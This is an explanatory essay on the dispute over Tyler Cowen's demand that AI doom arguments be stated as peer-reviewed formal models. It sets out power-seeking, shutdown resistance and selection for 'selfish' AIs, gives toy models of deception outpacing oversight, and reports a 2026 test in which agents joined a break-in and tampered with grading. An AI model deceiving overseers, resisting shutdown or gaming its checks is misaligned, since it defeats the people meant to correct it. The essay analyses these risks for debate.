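# The 2023 demand that AI doom arguments be stated as a formal, peer-reviewed model

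## The 2023 dispute and the ideas behind it

In the spring of 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked people who predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity to state their argument as a mathematical model and send it to a scientific journal. By his account nobody had done so in about twenty years of serious discussion. He was mostly addressing researchers and bloggers who study the risks of advanced AI. Some pointed to arguments they had already split into numbered premises, with a probability on each. Others built economic models, proved theorems or got papers through peer review, and some replied that nobody would learn anything new from a model. Cowen repeated the request in 2025.

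The two sides came from different traditions, and part of their dispute was over terms whose meanings each took for granted. "AI catastrophe", or "AI doom", means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI. "Model" is harder to define because economists use it in a narrower sense than most people do.

### The argument for AI catastrophe

The argument usually runs as follows. Companies are building AI agents, systems that carry out long chains of actions to reach a goal, and these may become better than people at planning, research, persuasion and most other work that brings power. Developers train an agent by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing its goals into it directly. The agent may end up pursuing something they did not intend, because human wishes are hard to state exactly and training covers only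 some of the situations the agent will meet. An AI whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend is *misaligned*. A capable misaligned agent would have reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, and to resist being shut down, because doing so helps with almost any goal. If such agents were better at this than the people trying to stop them, humans could permanently lose control of the future or die out.

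The step about money and computing power is called *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including power. An agent trying to cure a disease and an agent trying to win at chess would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish its task after being turned off. Writers on AI risk call it *power-seeking* when an agent acquires resources, influence or protection from shutdown as a means to something else. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what would be useful to an agent, which is weaker than a claim about what the agent will do. A person who would gain from robbing a bank may still not do it, because the attempt is risky, honest work pays well enough, or he or she objects to theft. Much of the later modelling concerns conditions like these.

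Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, has proposed another route to the same behaviour. He argues that natural selection will act on AI systems. According to Boudry and Friederich's summary in *The Selfish Machine?*, this would leave the systems with drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources, much like those of evolved animals.

Economists and AI risk writers both describe agents using a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent's choices can be described as seeking the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each number by the outcome's probability. Suppose a builder's utility function gives 10 to a finished bridge, 6 to a half-finished one and 0 to no bridge. Offered either a certain half-finished bridge or a coin toss between a finished bridge and nothing, the builder takes the half-finished bridge, because 6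 is more than 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The numbers summarize a consistent pattern of choice, and the builder need not have them in mind. In the argument about AI, misalignment is a difference between two utility functions, one describing what the system pursues and one describing what people want. Whether a utility function is a good description of a trained AI system is disputed.

### What economists mean by a model

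Economists use *formal model* to mean a set of explicit assumptions, usually mathematical, from which results follow, whereas in AI research a model is a trained system, such as the one behind a chatbot. The economist's assumptions normally describe a few agents, what each of them wants, and the constraints they act under. The economist then looks for an *equilibrium*, a state in which no agent has a reason to change what it is doing, and works out what is true in that state.

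A market for bread has all of these parts. The agents are buyers and bakers. Each buyer takes a loaf only if it is worth at least its price to them, and each baker bakes a loaf only if the price covers its cost. Suppose these choices add up so that, at a price of P dollars, buyers want 100 − 10P loaves a day and bakers offer 10P. The market is in equilibrium when 100 − 10P = 10P, which gives a price of $5 and sales of 50 loaves a day. At a higher price, bakers would have bread left over and cut the price. At a lower price, some buyers would go without and offer more.

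Now the town collects a tax of $2 a loaf from the bakers. When buyers pay P, bakers keep P − 2, so the condition becomes 100 − 10P = 10(P − 2), and the new price is $6. Bakers keep $4 and sales fall to 40 loaves. The bakers hand over the whole tax, but buyers bear half of it, $1 on each loaf. The result would be the same if the town collected the tax from the buyers instead. Most people do not guess this beforehand, and economists value models for results of this kind.

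The next step is *comparative statics*, which means working out how the result changes when one assumption changes. Suppose that bakers respond more sharply to price and offer 30P − 100 loaves. Without a tax, the price is still $5 and sales are still 50 loaves. With the $2 tax, the condition is 100 − 10P = 30(P − 2) − 100, so the price rises to $6.50 and sales drop to 35 loaves. Buyers now bear $1.50 of the tax. In general, the buyers' share is the bakers' response to price divided by the sum of both sides' responses (10/20 in the first case and 30/40 in the second), so the side that responds more to price pays less of the tax.

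Buyers in a real town don't behave this neatly, but a critic can point to a particular line and say that it is wrong, and anyone can then check whether the conclusion still holds after a correction. An economist with sales records can also estimate the two responses instead of making them up. Without such records, the choice of slopes determines who pays. The same worry applies to a model of AI catastrophe, whose agents might be AI systems, the companies that build them and the people who oversee them, because nobody has records of past cases.

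Cowen also wanted the model to go through *peer review*, in which the editors of a journal or conference send a manuscript to experts, called referees, who criticize it and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. Referees miss errors and sometimes reject good work, but an author has to answer specialists who have no stake in the conclusion. Much of the writing on AI catastrophe had appeared on blogs and internet forums, where readers can criticize a piece after it is published but no editor can require the writer to respond.

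### The participants

Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia. According to Topol's *Tyler Cowen the prototypic polymath*, he has written 17 books and runs a grant programme, Emergent Ventures. Most of his side of the dispute appeared on Marginal Revolution, the blog he shares with the economist Alex Tabarrok.

Russ Roberts, also an economist, hosts the interview podcast EconTalk, whose archive goes back to 2006. In 2023 he was affiliated with Shalem College in Jerusalem and the Hoover Institution at Stanford University (EconTalk, 2023). Roberts interviewed people from both camps at length that year, and Cowen made the best-known version of his request on the programme.

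Eliezer Yudkowsky is the most prominent of the people who expect a catastrophe, and among the most pessimistic. He has worked on the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff study how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018) lists him as a senior researcher. He also founded LessWrong, the forum where users first developed many of the arguments. Two bloggers from the same circle, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, responded to Cowen's posts. Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes Astral Codex Ten, and Mowshowitz writes long regular surveys of AI news.

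Hendrycks has a more conventional academic profile. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, and wrote the paper that prompted one of Cowen's requests for a model.

People in this debate often state their *p(doom)*, the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Hendrycks put his above 80%, as Cowen reported in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). Alexander gave 33% in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, and added that a survey of AI researchers suggested a median of 5 to 10%. These numbers are judgements, because nobody has past cases from which to compute a frequency. Two people who give the same number may also have different events in mind. Alexander's 33% is for human extinction caused by AI, while others also count futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything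 important. Some people give the probability of disaster if someone builds very capable AI, which is higher than a probability that allows for nobody building it.

### March to August 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a new version of the technology behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 14 March (Guzman 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). OpenAI reported in *GPT-4* that the new system scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor scored around the bottom 10%. Arguments about AI that a small circle had discussed for years now reached a much larger public.

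On 27 March Cowen posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on Marginal Revolution. He called AI a transformational technology whose longer-term effects nobody, including Yudkowsky, could foresee, and concluded that society should go ahead with it. He did not oppose safety work, and mentioned that he had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. In the post he declined to argue with the pessimists on their own terms and did not ask them for a model, but within about two weeks he was inviting them to submit a paper. Alexander and Mowshowitz both wrote replies to the March post. Alexander's was the sharper, and he closed his discussion of probabilities by asking Cowen for a specific case and a number.

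Two days after Cowen's post, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March but became public on 29 March, the same day as DW's report *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023). Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the signers, and the institute eventually counted more than 31,000 signatures. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to a pause, so the strength of the argument for catastrophe now bore on a specific policy proposal.

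Around April 10, Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution (2023) that he had asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper with a formal model of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He took the answer to mean that no such paper existed, and encouraged readers to write one. A day or so later he reprinted a comment from Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI. Ngo agreed that researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, had not tried hard enough to clarify their arguments in formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would add much insight. Also in April, Cowen answered Hendrycks's paper on natural selection with a post that had "Model this!" in its headline, and asked for a model in which humans choose which AI systems to keep and how to reward them.

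The dispute then moved to EconTalk. Roberts released an interview with Yudkowsky on 8 May. According to the programme notes for *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023), Yudkowsky believes that everyone on earth will die once AI becomes smarter than people. Cowen appeared on 15 May, in *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Asked in effect to respond to Yudkowsky, he said that he had looked for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end and had found none.

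A listener soon posted two passages from the interview on a forum of the effective altruism movement, a community with a long interest in AI risk. The post was titled *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It linked to a betting question on the website Manifold about whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge, by 15 October 2023, that someone had developed such a model. The outcome therefore depended on what Cowen would accept, which was left open. Commenters on the post gave early versions of several later responses. One pointed to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that divides the argument into premises. Another thought that any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge". A third had written a small simulation in which AI systems first become better aligned and then rapidly worse,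 once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. This reader had sent it to Cowen and reported that they both agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. After this it was hard to treat the worry as confined to a few bloggers. But the statement did not meet Cowen's demand to see the assumptions and the steps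 between them, because a list of signatures is evidence of what experts believe and doesn't give their reasons.

Replies continued through the summer. Roberts interviewed Mowshowitz on 27 June, and EconTalk released the interview on 7 August as *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023). Mowshowitz argued that public discussion of extinction was shallow because people assumed one had to be either for or against technological progress.

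## What the economists asked for

Cowen never set out his request as a list. He made it in pieces between April 2023 and the end of 2025, in blog posts and on podcasts, and stressed different parts at different times. Taken together, his statements contain six requirements:

1. A mathematical model of the process by which AI would bring about the catastrophe.
2. Assumptions that outsiders can inspect and dispute.
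3. Tests of the model against data.
4. Peer review.
5. A *literature*, meaning a body of papers that cite, test and correct one another, as distinct from any single paper.
6. Sound *risk communication*, the practice of telling the public about a danger in a way that helps people judge how large it is and what to do about it.

Work can meet several of these requirements but not the rest, which is partly why some people could point Cowen to an existing answer while others agreed with him that there was none.

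### A mathematical model with open assumptions

In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen printed a question he had put to GPT-4. He asked for the leading attempt at a "canonical paper" on AGI risk in a refereed science journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" working toward the conclusion that the risk is fairly high. To calibrate a model is to choose its numbers so that its results match known facts. For example, an economist might set the slopes in a model of the bread market so that it reproduces last year's recorded price and sales. Cowen's wording excluded any paper that modelled the same process and found a low risk, although a reader could learn just as much from one.

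GPT-4's answer included a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which has no formal model, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which is not a journal article. Cowen noted that GPT models tend to generate fake references rather than answers that none exist, so he gave GPT-4's answer some weight. He had also asked several people who ought to know, and one replied "zero".

Cowen expected a model because the probabilities were so large. If the chance of catastrophe is 99%, 80% or even 30%, he argued, someone should be able to demonstrate "the basic mechanics and interlocking pieces". This argument is strongest against people who give the highest probabilities. Someone who gives 5% because several stories each seem slightly possible may have no particular mechanism in mind, but someone who gives 99% presumably thinks catastrophe follows from conditions that are almost certain to hold,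 and Cowen could fairly ask what those are. He added that the lack of a paper did not make the claims wrong.

On EconTalk in May, Cowen put more weight on the model itself. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him telling Roberts that in about 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." He said that for COVID and climate change, a sceptic can look at many models, decide whether they like them, and check them against data. Critics dispute the comparison. "Show us your models," he said. "Let us see their assumptions and let's talk about those."

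A model can be mathematical and open to inspection but contain no data, like the simulation of AI deception that a forum reader sent to Cowen. For a much simpler example with invented numbers, suppose that overseers' skill at catching deception starts at 2 and grows by 10% a year, while the systems' skill at deceiving starts at 1 and grows by 20%. The systems catch up after t years, where 1.2^t = 2 × 1.1^t, so t is about 8. If oversight improves by 15% a year instead, the systems take a little over 16 years to catch up, and if it improves by 20% or more, they never do.

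Anyone can see and change the model's two starting points and two growth rates. But those numbers don't come from measurements, so the 8-year figure is not evidence about the real world. The model also doesn't show that the world would end, because a system that can deceive its overseers may have no reason to, and one that did would still have to overcome everyone else.

### Peer review and a literature

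Cowen suggested *Nature* or *Science* for the paper, and conceded that top journals can be closed or unfair. In that case, he wrote on Marginal Revolution, the author could post the paper and the referees' reports online for everyone else to judge, and then try a lesser journal. He also complained that he had never seen Alexander or Mowshowitz cite even a good example of a rejected paper. At this stage, he wanted specialists to examine the argument and leave a record of their objections, even if the journal rejected the paper. He expected those objections to be very different from the feedback on online forums.

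Peer review doesn't require a formal model, as Richard Ngo's reply showed. In Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), Ngo named the only peer-reviewed paper he knew of that made the case for AI risk, and said his own was under review at a leading machine learning conference. He wrote it to establish misaligned, power-seeking AGI as "a credible scientific hypothesis". He saw little use for a formal model because he thought most people who found the hypothesis credible would prioritize further research whether they put its probability nearer 10% or 90%. Referees can still check whether a paper without equations describes AI training correctly and whether its conclusions follow.

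Cowen had already rejected Ngo's paper. At the end of his April post on Marginal Revolution, he linked to it as "not close to counting", along with Carlsmith's report and a survey of unsolved safety problems by Hendrycks and colleagues. He did not explain what they lacked. Carlsmith's report states its premises clearly enough for anyone to dispute them, so Cowen presumably wanted a model of the process, peer review, or both. The forum reader who proposed Carlsmith's report after the EconTalk interview correctly guessed that Cowen would not like it.

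AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, did include an explicit model, though it was not submitted to a journal. Cowen praised a critique of the model's assumptions in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025).

### Risk communication

Cowen asked whether people worried about AI were right about the danger and, separately, whether they described it responsibly. He told Roberts that they write very long pieces online that "just stack arguments vertically and raise the level of anxiety". He called this bad practice in virtually any theory of risk communication.

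The same arguments can support very different conclusions depending on how they combine. Suppose a writer gives three independent arguments, each with an 80% chance of being right. If any one of them being right is enough for a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. If all three must be right, it is 0.8³, or about 51%. A long essay can frighten readers equally in both cases, but someone writing a formal model has to specify which case applies.

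Cowen objected to Hendrycks announcing a probability above 80% on the basis of verbal arguments, though not to verbal arguments as such. When he asked Hendrycks for a model, he admitted on Marginal Revolution that plenty of his own papers were strings of verbal arguments. He asked how secure, robust and validated a model had to be before Hendrycks, as director of the Center for AI Safety, felt justified in making such a number public. He also asked which practices Hendrycks was following and whether risk communication professionals had validated them.

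A writer could meet this requirement without mathematics by stating the uncertainty plainly and telling readers what they can do. Even a carefully reviewed model could still reach the public as a single alarming number.

### The challenge post, the market and the supposed bounty

A listener posted the EconTalk excerpts on the effective altruism forum and LessWrong, and described them as a challenge to Yudkowsky and to both communities. Cowen put it more mildly, saying he had been inviting people who share Yudkowsky's view "simply to join the discourse".

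The betting question linked in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* was a poor test of whether anyone had met the request, because its terms covered only what Cowen acknowledged in public. People who bet on "no" would have won even if a good model existed, as long as Cowen had not read it or had not said so publicly. The terms also did not require data, peer review or a literature. When Cowen returned to the subject at length two years after the October 2023 deadline, he did not acknowledge any such model.

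Cowen had not offered a bounty for a model, though some readers believed he had. One LessWrong user promised to add $300 to the prize, then corrected the mistake but kept the $300 on offer. The user wanted a model of how much more capable an AI becomes as it gets more resources for improving itself, and gave two examples. In the computer game Factorio, miners dig up the materials for making more miners, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the available ore. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, can also produce a slightly better version of itself, but the user thought it obvious that repeating this would never lead to a takeoff. Many arguments for AI catastrophe rely on self-improvement that resembles the miners more than the compiler, and a formal model would have to include an assumption about which it resembles.

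Other readers could not tell what Cowen thought was missing. One asked whether he had heard of the existing models in which AI automates and transforms the economy. Another replied that those models stop before the AI kills anyone. The first reader answered that simple game theory and Carlsmith's premises covered that part, and asked what different kind of thing Cowen wanted. Both had a point, because the economic models were mathematical but covered only the early stages, while Carlsmith's report addressed the catastrophe without modelling how the world gets there.

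### What Russ Roberts pressed for

Roberts asked his guests for something less formal. On EconTalk on 6 March 2023, he told the neuroscientist Erik Hoel that Hoel was the first person to alarm him about AI. Roberts had interviewed Bostrom about *Superintelligence* in 2014 and remained a sceptic. He asked Hoel for "the central argument", and Hoel answered that companies may soon build things both more general and more intelligent than any person. Hoel said that humans have not lived alongside anything comparable since the other human species disappeared, and that our ancestors probably exterminated those species.

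Hoel kept the argument broad on purpose. He said writers like Bostrom sometimes describe too specific a scenario, such as an AI that runs a paperclip factory and turns everyone into paperclips, and listeners then quibble over the particulars. Cowen, by contrast, wanted details that people could dispute. A broad argument gives critics less to attack, which also makes it harder to test. Hoel also drew a different lesson from climate change. People who don't believe any specific model of future temperatures can still agree on some reasonable rules, and he thought the same was true of AI.

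Hoel had written about other human species sitting around a campfire and inviting *Homo sapiens* to join them, because the newcomer had better tools and could be useful. Roberts, an economist whom Bostrom's more analytical case had left unconvinced, said that the image made the hair on the back of his neck stand up and opened him to the possibility that the "more analytical arguments" had some merit. This counts a little against Cowen's view of how to communicate risk, though it is one person's reaction, and a story can be frightening whether or not the argument behind it is sound.

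Roberts then objected that a chatbot may pass a school exam because it has a lot of data, but it isn't sentient and is "not going to have desires". A formal model would not automatically resolve this objection, because an economist would normally begin by giving the AI a utility function, which assumes that it has desires.

One listener to the May interview with Yudkowsky thought the main problem was explaining the argument. In the LessWrong discussion *EconTalk podcast Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI*, the listener wrote that "inferential gaps" are hard to bridge in an hour and that a general audience might need to hear the argument at five levels of difficulty.

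On EconTalk (2023) in June, Roberts asked Mowshowitz in what sense AI models were smart. He said that Google's search engine has access to far more than he does but that nobody should call it smart, and he asked whether ChatGPT was really different or "kind of the same thing but more so". Mowshowitz put it somewhere in the middle. He thought a reported IQ score of 155 mostly showed that the test was not measuring what people supposed, but that the system did have some understanding and would get smarter. Roberts also asked whether ChatGPT could produce an idea that changed how he saw the world, as Mowshowitz's metaphor of a "dial of progress" had. Mowshowitz said the current version would not do so spontaneously but might get to something interesting with the right prompting.

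Any model of an AI catastrophe has to include assumptions about what the AI can do and what it is trying to do. Cowen wanted those assumptions written down, and Roberts asked why he should believe them.

### Cowen's restatement in 2025

In November 2025 a listener wrote to Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2025), that it was depressing to watch him and Mowshowitz talk past each other, and asked what would make the discussion more productive. Cowen answered that people who are more worried than he is should go through peer review and develop a literature, and that as far as he could tell "they still refuse to do this". He placed the burden of proof on them, because most superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) and market prices did not support their view either. By September 2026, according to Yglesias's *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*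 (2026), Cowen was challenging them to make predictions that people could base investments on.

Cowen had another reason to ask for a strong case. He thought worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain, according to the programme description he reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* in 2023.

The request had changed since 2023. Cowen's answer emphasized the need for a literature and did not mention mathematics. He cited the economist Bryan Caplan's advice to trust literatures rather than individual papers, and said a literature lets people see which questions are critical. He gave the example of climate research, where the case for warming had held up, with support from many different sources, but the claim that the costs of warming are rising had turned out to be much weaker. He did not think anyone would have learned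 this from "weird blog commentators".

"Refuse" was too strong if taken literally, because Ngo had named a peer-reviewed paper in 2023, writing on Cowen's blog. The complaint that no literature had formed is harder to answer, because a few papers don't make a literature until other researchers test and correct them.

Jeff Holmes, the podcast's producer, asked why people should have to take the slow academic route when so much of the discussion was happening in essays and on social media. Cowen replied that they should do both, and that there had been time, since by his estimate Yudkowsky had been making the argument for 15 to 20 years. Holmes also brought up Refine, an AI service that comments on papers as a referee would. Cowen had not used it but strongly suspected it would help, if the worriers first wrote research papers for it to check.

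A year later, Refine provided some evidence about how much human referees miss. Cowen (2026) quoted *The Economist*'s account in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. Refine randomly picked 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026 and checked them with several AI models and a human reviewer. The check flagged 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error. This supports Caplan's advice, since even the best journals accept some papers with serious mistakes. Refine did not count the errors that referees had already caught or look at the papers they had rejected, so the results do not show that peer review is useless. *The Economist* also described an experiment on economic theory papers by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University, who found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but does not yet reliably replace human judgement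 in finding one.

Cowen told Holmes that he had urged some philanthropists to pay for peer-reviewed work on AI risk, which he thought would not cost much. He had also volunteered to referee for free, but nobody had called. He said he did not understand why, but suspected that some of the key figures "just don't want that kind of scrutiny". He accepted that they were sincere, but thought their lack of trust in peer review reflected some insecurity about their arguments. He gave no direct evidence for this, and the replies from 2023 suggest more ordinary reasons. Ngo had doubted that a formal model would clarify much, and one reader of the effective altruism forum wanted to pay a well-regarded economist to develop models of AI risk but lacked the funding.

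## The request to model natural selection among AIs

Cowen rarely said what a satisfactory model of AI catastrophe would contain. He came closest in April 2023, when he named two assumptions he wanted in a model of natural selection among AIs. He was answering a paper released a month earlier, in which Hendrycks argued, mostly in words, that evolution will favour AIs over humans.

### Hendrycks's argument

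The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes, and Hendrycks argued that AIs will meet all of them. *Variation* means that individuals differ. Hendrycks expected many AIs rather than one, because companies, armies and private users want different things and will adapt their systems to suit. *Retention* means that each version resembles earlier ones. Developers modify existing systems and reuse the same designs and data, and Hendrycks's argument requires only resemblance, not exact copying. *Differential fitness* means that some variants spread more than others, as when users switch to a more accurate system and competitors imitate it.

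These conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Hendrycks relied on competition to predict those. He argued that a company that checks everything its AI does will lose to one that doesn't, so people will hand over more and more decisions to AIs. In his example, a company gives an AI detailed instructions for its advertisements. After a year of good results, the company just asks for a new campaign, and eventually the AI may have access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

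He then argued that selfish AIs will do best in this environment. By "selfish" he meant behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of people, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will usually perform better. An AI that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. People who reward an AI for answers they believe to be true will also reward it for repeating their false beliefs.

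Hendrycks considered the mechanisms that lead animals to help one another and concluded that most of them would not protect people from AIs. Animals help their relatives, but AIs are not related to people. Animals also help those who can return the favour, but people would have little to offer a far more capable AI. He put more hope in deliberate measures, such as designing AIs' motives carefully, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

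The argument is weakest at the step from "some AIs will spread" to "selfish AIs will spread". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats that step in words without modeling it. The paper appeared two months after Cowen's request and draws heavily on "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans".

### Cowen's two assumptions

Cowen's first assumption was that people would reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. On Marginal Revolution he pointed out that users already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and concluded that for a while AIs would evolve to please us. Some buyers might want a ruthless AI, but Cowen said he did not look for ruthlessness when hiring employees or research assistants. He thought the main question was how much ruthlessness people would put into their AIs when many separate buyers were choosing.

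Cowen complained that Hendrycks's paper had little on these choices and relied on strange examples. These included a dog that pushed children into the Seine to rescue them, and people in India who bred cobras to collect a bounty, a story Cowen thought was probably false. The complaint was mostly fair. Hendrycks listed usefulness among the traits that help an AI spread, but did not work out how strong the pressure towards usefulness would be compared with the pressure towards selfishness.

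The second assumption was that people can write contracts with AIs. Cowen relied on a standard result in economics that a *principal*, the person who wants work done, can get the *first-best* from a *risk-neutral agent*, the one who does the work. The principal can usually see the result of the work but not the effort behind it. The first-best is the outcome they would reach if the principal could see and dictate that effort. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average payment, so it values a certain $50 the same as a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing.

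Suppose an orchard produces a harvest worth $100 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Good years come 80% of the time if the tenant works hard and 50% of the time otherwise, and the tenant finds hard work as unpleasant as losing $20. Hard work adds $30 to the average harvest, which is more than $20, so the tenant works hard in the first-best outcome. A fixed wage won't achieve this, because the tenant gets the same pay either way. But the owner can rent out the orchard for $55 a year and let the tenant keep the harvest. A tenant who works hard then gains 80 − 55 − 20 = $5 on average, and one who doesn't loses $5. So the tenant works hard, and the owner collects $55 without monitoring the tenant.

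A risk-averse tenant would worry about owing rent after a bad harvest. The owner could instead take a lower rent plus a share of the harvest, but then the tenant gains less from working. Cowen accepted that risk-averse AIs would shirk too much, though he thought they would still do a fair amount of work. If they did none, people might stop investing in them.

The result depends on the tenant paying the rent in bad years too. If the tenant has no savings, the owner can collect only after a good harvest. The tenant will then work only if the rent is below about $33, which gives the owner about $27 a year on average. The owner gets more, $50, by claiming the whole harvest and accepting that the tenant won't work. The first-best outcome is lost even though the tenant is still risk-neutral. An AI that owns nothing and has no preference against deletion is in the same position, because nobody can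 punish it.

The contract also works only if the tenant cannot keep both the harvest and the orchard. Among people, courts and police prevent this. An AI that could seize the payment, or copy itself somewhere its owner can't reach, would have no reason to accept less under a contract. Cowen partly allowed for this when he said that people could use contracts "at least for some while".

Another weakness is that owners can pay only for what they can measure. A tenant who keeps the whole harvest for one year may neglect the trees. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that strong incentives for one measurable activity can draw effort away from others. The paper opens with a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents joined a break-in at Hugging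 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system rather than into the assigned tasks. As Brennan and colleagues acknowledge, this does not establish how the agents came to behave that way, but it does suggest that a contract based on a score would need a score that the AI can't tamper with.

### When ruthless AIs spread

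Cowen's assumptions and Hendrycks's can go into the same small model. The one below is only an illustration with invented numbers, and neither of them proposed it. It uses *replicator dynamics*, a standard tool of evolutionary theory in which a type's share of the population grows if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse.

Suppose some AIs are compliant and others are ruthless, meaning that they break rules when it pays. Firms copy AIs in proportion to the profit they bring. In each period a compliant AI leaves one copy. A ruthless AI earns more by a fraction b, so it leaves 1 + b copies unless someone detects it, which happens with probability d. A detected AI leaves no copies, and its firm pays a penalty large enough to prevent L further ruthless copies. On average, then, the number of ruthless AIs grows in each period by the factor

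(1 − d)(1 + b) − dL.

Ruthless AIs spread if this is greater than 1, which happens when d is less than b / (1 + b + L).

| Profit edge of ruthless AIs (b) | Penalty on the firm (L) | Ruthless AIs spread if detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 9.1% |
| 10% | 2 copies | 3.2% |
| 50% | none | 33.3% |
| 50% | 2 copies | 14.3% |

With a profit edge of 10%, no penalty, and overseers detecting 5% of ruthless AIs in each period, the growth factor is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, and ruthless AIs go from 1% of the population to half of it in about 104 periods. If overseers detect 12%, the factor is 0.968 and ruthless AIs decline.

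Cowen's first assumption is about b. If ruthless AIs displease their own users, b is smaller and may be negative. If it is negative, ruthless AIs die out even if nobody detects them. Contracts and liability laws raise L. Hendrycks's worry about deception is mainly that d will fall as AIs become more capable. Suppose d starts at 12% and falls by a twentieth of its value each period. Ruthless AIs then lose about a tenth of their share over the first six periods and gain from then on. Someone who looked only at the early periods would wrongly conclude that selection was making AIs safer.

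Keeping detection above the threshold doesn't eliminate ruthless AIs either. If one compliant copy in a thousand turns ruthless by accident and the growth factor is 0.968, ruthless AIs settle at about 3% of the population. Whether 3% is dangerous depends on what a single ruthless AI can do, which replicator dynamics don't describe. Even a population full of ruthless AIs isn't a catastrophe until someone adds a way for them to take control to the model.

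### Domesticated and feral AIs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich developed something close to Cowen's first assumption in *The Selfish Machine?*, a peer-reviewed reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*. An editor of a special issue on AI safety announced the paper in a forum post titled *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* and said it showed serious problems with the evolutionary argument.

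Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and an aggressive dog often leaves no puppies because people kill it or stop it from breeding. Hendrycks's evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals, whose reproduction nobody controls. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, an AI is "domesticated" as long as people decide which systems to copy. GPT-4, for example, did not produce its own successor by competing in the wild. An AI "goes feral" if it starts to copy itself without supervision, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs competing for computing power and money would be very dangerous.

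They claim that whether domesticated AIs are safe depends on what whoever selects them wants. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for lethality.

Market competition might still force developers to select for traits that nobody wants. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed. Airlines advertise their safety records, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. This is reasonable evidence that competition does not always erode safety. But a crash is public and very expensive for the airline, so both d and L would be high in the two-type model. An AI that quietly misleads its users may be much harder to catch.

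Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and developers understand its inner workings far less well than engineers understand a reactor. They reply that breeders worked for centuries without knowing any genetics. But breeders also sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, as Boudry and Friederich mention, so ignorance of the mechanism can cause harm even when people do the selecting.

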